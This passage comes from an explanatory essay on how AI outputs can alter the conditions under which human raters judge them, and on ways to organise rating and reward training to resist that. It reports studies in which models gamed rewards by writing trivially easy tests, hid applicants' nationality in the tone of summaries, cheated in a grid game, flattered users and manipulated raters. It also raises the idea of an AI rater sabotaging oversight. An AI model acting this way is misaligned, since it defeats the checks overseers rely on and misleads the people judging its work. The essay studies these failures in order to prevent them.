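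Repeating a few items to check whether people rate them consistently can be cheap. Ghafouri and colleagues suggest repeating 5 to 8 percent of each person's items, with at least 20 other items before each repeat. In their example, 500 repeats add $250 to a $5,000 project. They recommend at least 15 to 20 repeats per person, but that gives only a rough score for an individual. Someone who generally makes the same choice 80 percent of the time could easily score anywhere from 60 to 95 percent on 20 repeats.

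Having a rater rate the same item twice can reveal the effect of the rater's state only if that state differs between the two occasions. A rater who is exhausted both times may make the same mistake twice and look consistent. Developers should place one copy early in a shift and the other late, or one before a block of a model's outputs and the other after it. Half the items should appear in the reverse order on a different day, so that the effects of memory and practice aren't mistaken for tiredness.

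When raters unknowingly label the same examples twice, the direction of their changes matters more than the number. In *I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this* (2026), a study of a rhetorical habit in research papers, two annotators each unknowingly relabelled 80 examples and kept their original label for 61 and 67 of them. One changed three examples to "annoying" and four from "annoying" to something else, which suggests ordinary variation. If a rater relabelling answers late in the day changed fifteen from "wrong" to "right" and only three from "right" to "wrong", that would suggest the rater was becoming more lenient.

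But a small set of repeated examples can fail to reveal a real drift. The other annotator called 5.6 percent of the examples from 2026 papers annoying in one batch and 10 percent in a second batch on a different day. Among that person's repeated examples, only two ratings changed to "annoying" and none changed away from it, too few to confirm a trend. Because the examples came in random order, the drift raised the rate for every kind of paper alike, so it affected comparisons between kinds less than the rates themselves.

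### Invalid ratings or honest ambivalence?

Developers who find inconsistent raters may want to discard their ratings, and this can change the results considerably. Ghafouri and colleagues report that removing the less consistent annotators from the PluriHarms data reversed the majority's verdict on 18.6 percent of prompts and moved mean harm ratings by about 13 points on a 100-point scale.

Li and colleagues' appendix supports smaller effects. The 13 points are the gap between the more consistent and less consistent halves of the annotators, so dropping the less consistent half would move the overall mean by about 6.6 points. In a simulation with five annotators per prompt, using only the more consistent half reversed 17 of the 150 verdicts (11 percent), and using only the less consistent half reversed 11 verdicts. Together these make 28 reversals, or 18.7 percent, which is probably where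 the headline figure comes from. The study also used mostly borderline prompts, whose verdicts flip more easily than those on ordinary prompts.

The less consistent annotators gave lower harm ratings, as one would expect if tiredness made people both erratic and lenient. But the measure of consistency may also have produced this pattern. It compares how much a person's ratings vary within a theme, such as self-harm, with how much they vary across random sets of prompts. Prompts within a theme aren't equally harmful, so someone who rates a mild one 20 and a severe one 80 may be judging carefully, yet will look less consistent than someone who rates both 90. Removing annotators who score as inconsistent on this measure could therefore remove some of the most discerning raters and make the remaining ratings stricter.

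A person can honestly give different ratings to the same item. Someone with a weak preference might choose answer A three times out of four, so two of their choices will sometimes differ even though both reflect that preference. Ghafouri and colleagues accept that training on such a preference can be defensible. They would exclude ratings with no preference behind them, such as scores of 10 and 100 for the same greeting, but developers can't always distinguish the two cases just by repeating an item. Li and colleagues similarly treat disagreement between people as information about their different values instead of noise.

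Developers could detect changes in rating conditions by checking whether a rater's inconsistency follows those conditions. Someone who chooses the longer answer 60 percent of the time in both the morning and the evening seems ambivalent. But if the share rises to 80 percent every evening, something about the evening is affecting the ratings. Discarding that person's data would hide the effect, so developers should look for such patterns before they filter out inconsistent raters.

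Consistency also doesn't show that a rating is right. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, recommends calibration tasks and periodic audits to catch labels that change over time. But if every rater has been hurried since the project began, their labels may never change, and a developer would need a standard from outside the project to compare them with.

### Comparison with untimed expert ratings

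Developers can check raters' judgments against those of experts who have no deadline. A developer would give the experts a random sample of comparisons that raters had already judged, let them look things up, and hide the earlier verdicts. The sample has to include comparisons on which every rater agreed, because experts who review only disputed ones will miss the errors that all the raters share.

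Mou and colleagues describe a large precedent from radiology, in which researchers compared 117,402 reports by trainee radiologists with the final versions after senior staff had reviewed them. The two versions became less alike as the working day went on, although similarity partly recovered around midday. This recovery was weaker towards the end of the week. Similarity is only a rough guide to accuracy, and the senior staff weren't judging independently because they reviewed the trainees' drafts. A blind review would avoid the second problem.

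Experts also know more than raters, so time pressure may not be the reason their verdicts differ. Developers could estimate the deadline's effect by giving a second group of equally qualified experts the raters' three-minute limit and comparing the two expert groups' verdicts. Doing this for both model A and model B would show which model's outputs get less scrutiny when time is short.

Having experts check ratings is expensive. A three-minute rating costs 75 cents at $15 an hour, while twenty minutes of a specialist's time costs $8 at the lowest platform rate advertised for law, medicine and finance, and $100 at the highest. If experts and raters disagreed on a fifth of comparisons, detecting a net shift of 3 percentage points towards longer answers would take about 1,700 expert ratings and cost between $14,000 and $170,000. Experts are also less useful for judging whether an answer is pleasant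 or too blunt, because their taste has no special authority.

### The cost to raters' privacy

Monitoring people closely enough to detect tiredness reveals a lot about them. Abdulmumin and colleagues published the time of every label, along with charts of each annotator's working sessions and rest periods. They compared this record with the university calendar and found that two of the three annotators, who were students, finished labelling the day before a pause in non-academic activities. They identify the students only as A, B and C, but anyone who knew who the students were might be able to work out when each had been busy or idle.

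Measuring a rater's state directly is more intrusive than estimating it from their work. Mortágua simulated assigning work by mood and tiredness, where each person's mood could change in any of three periods a day. A real version would need an up-to-date estimate of every worker's mood, which an employer could also use to cut someone's hours. Estimating tiredness from the number of completed items requires much less personal information, as does Mou and colleagues' method, which tracks only whether a person's recent answers were correct.

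Monitoring can also distort the data it collects. A contractor who knows that very fast work looks suspicious may finish reading and then wait before clicking, so the recorded time no longer measures effort. A contractor who fears losing work is unlikely to admit being exhausted.

Some of this information wouldn't help developers identify unreliable raters in advance anyway. Ghafouri and colleagues found that age, education, politics and personality explained almost none of the differences in annotators' consistency. The fixed-item experiment requires only each person's group, their ratings of the fixed items and a temporary code that links ratings from the same person, so developers don't need to measure anyone's mood. They can report the result for whole groups and then delete the codes.

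## How could rating be organised to resist it?

Developers can limit what outputs do to raters, make ratings depend less on the rater's state, or change what models learn from the ratings. Researchers have tested many such measures, but mostly to see whether they make ratings more accurate or models less biased. The tests rarely show whether a measure stops a model's outputs from changing the conditions under which people rate them.

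### Shorter outputs and smaller parts

The simplest way to protect a rater's time is to cap the length of answers, which leaves more of it for checking.

Making answers shorter or equal in length also changes which ones win. Wu and Aji (2023), in *Style Over Substance*, had GPT-4 write answers of about 100 and 50 words, some with deliberate errors, and asked online workers to compare them. They converted the results into Elo ratings, which are used in chess and give the expected share of wins for any pairing. Counting ties as half a win, a correct 50-word answer would win 42 percent of the time against a 100-word answer with several major errors. The correct answer would win 59 percent of the time if both had about 100 words, and 55 percent if both had about 50. Reading 100 words takes under half a minute, so the workers probably liked the extra detail.

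A cap on length may leave a model worse at questions that need long answers, because it would be trained only on short ones. Developers could instead have raters compare answers of similar length, but then the ratings would never show when a longer answer was better.

Developers could also remove bold text and lists before people rate the answers. This would keep answers from winning comparisons because of their formatting, but raters couldn't give credit for a list that made an answer clearer. Zhang and colleagues' formatting experiment doesn't show whether plain text would help people catch more errors.

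Another option is to split a long answer and give the parts to different raters. In *Human-AI Complementarity*, a Google DeepMind study, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) had people check single sentences from Gemini's answers, because reliable verdicts were easier to collect for sentences than for whole answers. No rater then has to check 700 words at once, but a rater who sees only one sentence may not notice that the answer contradicts itself or leaves out a warning.

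Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, found that splitting questions into subtasks helped much more on some tasks than on others. GPT-5-mini split the questions it was unsure about, proposed answers, and passed the most uncertain subtasks to people. Accuracy rose by 25 points on questions about long passages and by 10 on factual questions that required a search, but it didn't rise on three sets of questions about spotting deception. The researchers suspect that the subtasks covered what a conversation was about and missed whether the AI in it was being deceptive. The test used only 122 questions across eight datasets. People also saw the AI's proposed answers, so the gains can't all be credited to the splitting.

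### Workload, pay and order

The case for breaks and shorter shifts rests mainly on research on tiredness, which has conflicting results. Wu and Aji limited each online worker to 20 comparisons and required a wait of at least 20 seconds before each answer, but the workers penalised errors only slightly. Two 100-word answers take about 50 seconds to read at an ordinary pace, so the delay was too short to ensure that workers read both. In Maddalena's experiments, keeping an article on screen for a fixed 30 seconds did improve judgements.

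Limiting how much each person rates also has a drawback, because people learn from practice. Unassisted raters in Jain and colleagues' study were right 75.1 percent of the time in the first round and 82.7 percent in a later one. A daily limit would still let raters gain most of that experience, unlike a limit on the total number of items.

McDonnell, Lease and colleagues (2016) note in *Why Is That Relevant?* that people paid per task can earn more per hour by answering quickly, especially when any answer seems acceptable. Hourly pay removes this incentive, but an employer can still push for speed by flagging slow workers, as one of the Google raters described. Bonuses for correct verdicts, like those Wen's team paid, reward care directly but require items with known answers.

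A cheaper option is to mix outputs from several models at random in every queue, so that no model's outputs are more likely than another's to follow tiring ones. Mixing doesn't make raters less tired, though, so if one long-winded model exhausts them, they will judge all the models' outputs less carefully. Developers should also vary which answer comes first in a comparison. In Wu and Aji's study, experts favoured the second answer, while GPT-4 and Claude-1 favoured the first.

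### Reasons and separate scores

McDonnell and colleagues tested whether people judge better when they have to support their verdicts. Workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk judged whether 700 web pages were relevant to a search. In one version they gave only a verdict, and in another they also copied two or three sentences from the page to support it. The researchers collected about 10,000 judgements across these and a third version.

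A single worker's yes-or-no verdict was right 65 percent of the time, or 80 percent if the worker also had to find an excerpt. Combining five workers' verdicts raised these figures to 86 and 92 percent. The researchers ignored the excerpts when calculating accuracy, so the requirement probably helped by making workers look for one. Careless workers may also have avoided the more demanding version.

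Copying excerpts slowed experienced workers very little, to an average of 29 seconds per page instead of 27. These workers had done at least 20 tasks each, and they were about 8 percent of all workers but made half the judgements. Newcomers took longer to get used to copying excerpts.

In the third version, four reviewers saw the first worker's verdict and excerpt and could disagree. The combined verdict was right 96 percent of the time, compared with 92 percent for five people who each supplied their own excerpt.

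This method would be harder to use for chatbot answers. A rater can show that a web page is relevant by quoting a few sentences from it, but to show that the dose in the lisinopril answer is right, the rater would have to quote a medical source, which would take much longer than two extra seconds. It would also be better to ask for the quotation before the verdict, since people in the choice-blindness experiment readily defended choices they hadn't made.

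Separate scores for accuracy and style might stop a pleasant style from hiding errors. Wu and Aji asked judges to compare answers on accuracy, helpfulness and language separately. When GPT-4 gave a single overall verdict, a 100-word answer with several minor errors would beat a correct 50-word answer 65 percent of the time. When it judged accuracy alone, the flawed answer would win only 28 percent of the time. Separate scoring made little difference with online workers, for whom the flawed answer would win 59 percent of the time overall and 60 percent on accuracy.

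A separate question about accuracy can't help a rater who doesn't check the facts. It may work better if raters first have to look for errors, a step that improved the overall scores in Hosking and colleagues' study. Both additions lengthen the work, so raters could be more hurried if the developer keeps the old deadline.

### Adjusting what the reward model learns

Pairwise comparisons remove the effect of a general lift in mood, but the rater has to read two answers for each rating and can't record that both are bad.

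Developers could also give less weight to ratings made under poor conditions, such as the last hour of a long shift. In the earlier lisinopril example, with equal numbers of rested and hurried raters, the reward model learned a gap of 0.22 in the correct answer's favour instead of 1. If each hurried rating counted for a quarter as much, the correct answer would win 66 percent of the weighted comparisons and the gap would be 0.66. But 1,000 ratings weighted this way would carry only about as much information as 735 equally weighted ones.

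Giving some raters more weight than others only works if some raters have good conditions and the developer knows which ones. Weighting raters by how well they agree with the others would give hurried raters more influence wherever they were the majority. Alsagheer, Kamal and colleagues (2025), in *Governance Challenges in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, recommend weighting by reliability. They found that people who did well on a reasoning test repeated 92 percent of their verdicts, compared with 45 percent for the rest. But the study had only ten participants and didn't test the weighting.

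Developers can also correct the reward for features that raters are known to favour. *ODIN* (2024) separates content quality from length in the reward. *Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs* (2026) reports that ordinary training doubled the average length of a model's answers, from 1,171 to 2,343 tokens. Rescaling the reward to discourage unnecessary length kept the average at 1,178 tokens, while the model's score on a chat benchmark still rose from 77.2 to 92.8.

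Some corrections work less well. In *Eliminating Inductive Bias in Reward Models with Information-Theoretic Guidance* (2025), the best of the methods compared reduced the correlation between length and reward only from 0.533 to 0.468. Removing one bias can also strengthen others. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) argues that this happens when a reward model relies on several features that correlate with quality and with one another. If the reward model stops favouring long answers, training may push harder towards agreement with the user.

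Developers can track several biases at once by building the reward from scores for named behaviours. *From Constitutions to Control* (2026) did this with preferences from Google's Gemma, which was following Anthropic's written principles for Claude. Those principles discourage sycophancy, yet the fitted reward model gave it a positive weight. Because sycophancy had its own score, the researchers could see the problem and change the weight. Penalising sycophancy made the reward depend less on users' stated opinions.

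Sycophancy is harder to remove from a finished reward model. *One Bias After Another* (2026) measured how often reward models switched from a right answer to a wrong one suggested by the user. The attempted fix cut this rate from 36.5 to 16 percent for one model on one benchmark, but raised it from 75.6 to 88.7 percent for another model on maths questions.

These corrections don't depend on why raters favoured long or flattering answers, so they could reduce the reward for tiring or pleasing raters without anyone measuring tiredness or mood. But they cover only features a developer has thought to look for, and they can penalise length or warmth that a rested rater would have wanted.

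### Giving no credit for later ratings

When training adds up rewards over several steps, a model can benefit from making its later work easier to approve. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, propose a way to remove that benefit. The name stands for Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval. Ordinary reinforcement learning chooses each action to maximise

reward now + expected later rewards

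while MONA maximises

reward now + an overseer's approval of the action

The overseer, who could be a person or another model, judges whether the action looks useful for the rest of the task. The system can still learn to do things that help later, but only if the overseer can see in advance why they would.

In the experiment most relevant to rating conditions, a Gemini model wrote tests for a programming problem, then earned reward for writing a program that passed them. It earned a separate reward for making the tests valid and correct, but not for making them demanding. With ordinary training, the model learned to write very easy tests, such as ones that all had the same correct output, and then programs that passed them without solving the problem. With MONA, the reward for the tests didn't include the program's later score, so the model gained nothing by making them easy. The MONA model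 earned less reward in training but did better on separate, high-quality tests.

In another experiment, a model summarised loan applications without mentioning the applicant's nationality, then decided on each loan from its own summary. Nationality was a useful clue in the data. Ordinary training, unlike MONA, taught the model to hide nationality in the tone of the summary, describing the same finances more harshly for an English applicant than for a Welsh one.

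The last test was a small grid game in which a program could block a camera and score twice. In the released data, as restated in *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026), the program cheated 91.5 percent of the time after ordinary training. With MONA and a perfect overseer, it never cheated and did what the designers wanted 99.9 percent of the time. Heath then replaced the perfect overseer with one that had learned from examples. The best version still never cheated, but it did the task as intended only 11.9 percent of the time. Heath trained it for 1,536 steps, compared with about a million in the original, so longer training might have produced a more capable program or brought the cheating back.

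MONA would help in the simulated conversations about online bingo, because the first reply would get no reward for improving the user's mood at the next turn. It doesn't help when an output changes its own rating, as a long or flattering answer can. Farquhar and colleagues say that MONA can't solve sycophancy in single replies, and that a system trained with it still has an incentive to manipulate whoever gives the approval. Many developers already train on one response at a time, so MONA would change little for them. It matters more as training on longer conversations and tasks becomes common.

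The protection also disappears if approval depends on what happened afterwards. In a variation of the loan experiment, approval came from running a frozen copy of the model and seeing how its decision turned out, and the model went back to hiding nationality in its summaries. A developer who asked users a week later whether a reply had helped would similarly reward whatever the chatbot had done to them in the meantime. MONA also doesn't affect how a company chooses between finished models.

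MONA can also make a system less capable, because the system won't learn good strategies that the overseer doesn't understand. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of a famous move by the Go program AlphaGo, which top players first thought was a mistake. The researchers don't recommend MONA for 2025 systems, and suggest more monitoring instead.

### AI help for raters

An AI assistant can save raters time by finding errors for them. In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (2024), McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues trained models at OpenAI to criticise code. The models caught more bugs than paid human reviewers and found hundreds of errors in ChatGPT training data that people had rated "flawless", but they sometimes reported bugs that didn't exist. People working with the critics caught about as many bugs as the critics alone and reported fewer nonexistent ones.

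But an assistant's text can also reassure or hurry a rater. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) warns that a rater who is "spoon-fed" a persuasive explanation might always defer to it. Jain and colleagues tested this by showing people different parts of an AI fact-checker's work. They focused on the 280 sentences the AI was least sure about, on which people working alone were more accurate than the AI. Showing people only search results and quoted evidence made them more accurate. Adding the AI's verdict and reasoning helped when the AI was right, but made people less accurate than unaided raters when it was wrong.

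By the later round, when the raters had more experience, even the best form of help, the evidence, no longer improved their accuracy. Showing them the AI's full reasoning, verdict and confidence made them less accurate.

For *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (2026), Shi, Christ and colleagues collected 35,613 judgements from 416 people on tasks such as spotting deception and unsafe plans. Some people saw up to three candidate answers from Claude Sonnet, in random order and without the model's confidence. Others saw the task divided into subtasks, most of which Gemini had already filled in. The table compares these results with those for the quoted evidence and for a similar test by Xu and colleagues, who showed people two candidate answers.

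| Help | Change in people's accuracy when the AI was right | Change when the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Search results and quotations (Jain and colleagues) | +8.0 points | +2.5 points |
| Two candidate answers (Xu and colleagues) | +17.4 points | +5.3 points |
| Three candidate answers (Shi and colleagues) | +7.3 points | −16.1 points |
| Subtasks, mostly filled in (Shi and colleagues) | +11.5 points | −14.4 points |

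The two small gains in the last column could be due to chance. The losses below them are large. People shown three candidates corrected 20.6 percent of the model's errors, compared with 36.7 percent for people without help. This change did not show in overall accuracy, which fell by less than a point with three candidates and rose by two with subtasks.

People also approved more unsafe plans when they had help. They wrongly passed 10.3 percent of the detailed unsafe plans without help, 18.8 percent with candidate answers, and 15.1 percent with subtasks. Shi and colleagues didn't design the comparison to establish cause, so other differences between the groups may have contributed. Still, it is some of the most direct evidence that a model's text can raise a false approval rate, though the text here came from an assistant rather than the output under review.

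Developers should judge an assistant that critiques a model's answers for raters by how often the raters catch errors it missed. They should also be careful about how they train it, because an assistant rewarded when raters like its critiques has the same incentive to influence them as the model it is supposed to check.

### Replacing people

LLM judges don't get tired, and they are often more accurate than people. Jain and colleagues' fact-checker judged 87.7 percent of sentences correctly, compared with 80.6 percent for a majority vote of several people. Having people judge the sentences the AI was unsure about raised accuracy to 89.3 percent, and giving those people quoted evidence raised it to 91.3 percent.

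Later attempts to combine people and models did less well. Xu and colleagues gained 0.4 points over the AI alone. Across the 260 combinations that Shi and colleagues tried, the average result was 0.3 points worse than the better of the two sources. A combined system has to identify when the AI is likely to be wrong, and the models' confidence was often a poor indicator of this.

People remain useful as raters because their mistakes differ from those of models. In Shi and colleagues' tests, people were right on 12.7 percent of the items when Claude Sonnet was wrong. The correlation between people's errors and a model's was 0.41, compared with 0.60 between Sonnet's errors and Gemini's. Agreement between two LLM judges is therefore weaker evidence than agreement between an LLM judge and a person.

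LLM judges also have weaknesses. Social pressure can change their ratings, and using one to filter training data led the booking chatbot to learn a subtler form of manipulation. In Wu and Aji's study, GPT-4 favoured long answers more than people did. A judge trained on hurried people's ratings may also reproduce their preferences.

Automatic checks such as software tests avoid some of these problems, because a program either passes or fails. But they only measure what the tests cover, as Wen's team showed in a programming experiment.

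Jain and colleagues expect people to remain necessary because human values change and an AI can't know what people want in a new situation without asking them. They also argue that a capable AI rater might sabotage the process. Developers could have machines rate facts and code, and ask people to rate tone, tact and values. That would spare tired raters the tasks they do worst. But mood and expectations probably affect ratings of tone, tact and values most, and there is no answer key for checking whether those ratings have shifted.

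### When is it legitimate to influence raters?

Several of these measures influence raters on purpose. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025) went further in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* and tried to make people's stated preferences fit the training algorithm's assumptions. Participants learned a game in which a vehicle gains and loses points as it crosses a grid, then compared pairs of short routes.

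An algorithm might assume that people prefer the route that collects more points, or the one with better decisions. These standards can favour different routes, just as buying a lottery ticket may be a bad decision even if the ticket wins. The researchers tried three ways of moving people towards one standard or the other.

| Method | People per group | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Showing each route's score on the chosen standard | 39 to 43 | Clear shift towards either standard |
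| Teaching people to apply the standard | 10 | Clear shift towards either standard |
| Changing the question, for example to "Which path reflects better decision-making?" | 9 | Small shifts, clear only for points collected |

Rewards learned from the adjusted preferences usually led to near-optimal play more often. However, people who were trained to judge decisions in one game didn't apply that standard more closely in a new one, and the researchers suspect the training tired them out. In a version of the game with random events, a question meant to promote a third standard significantly shifted people towards judging decisions instead.

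Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues say they changed how people expressed their preferences, not the preferences themselves. There is a good case for this kind of influence. Every interface affects ratings somehow, even if the developer hasn't thought about the wording. The participants knew the rules of the game, and nobody told them to follow the displayed scores. Since the researchers had set the value of each move, they could also check that the learned rewards served the game's real goal.

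That check isn't available for most chatbot answers, because something like a letter of condolence has no true value that anyone can look up. If people form some preferences only when asked, as Ghafouri and colleagues argue, there may be no underlying preference for the interface to leave unchanged. Teaching raters to fit a formula could then make the data tidier by removing views that the formula can't express. The developer, who benefits from tidy data, would also decide which views to remove.

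A model can influence raters in ways few people would object to, such as quoting the exact line of a guideline so that a dose is easier to check. A rule that only developers may influence raters would forbid this. Where right answers are known, a better test is whether the influence helps raters tell right answers from wrong ones. The quoted evidence in Jain and colleagues' study helped raters do this, but the help that Shi and colleagues tested made people more likely to accept the model's answer whether it was right or wrong.

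For matters of taste, one could ask whether raters would stand by their ratings after learning what had influenced them. A rater who learns that the question drew their attention to accuracy will probably keep their rating, while one who learns that a compliment had cheered them up might not. But this test fails if the influence has also changed what the person would endorse. Once Bob believes the conspiracy theories, he would approve of having seen them. Someone then has to decide whether his earlier or later judgement counts, and none of the eight notions of alignment provides a way to choose.
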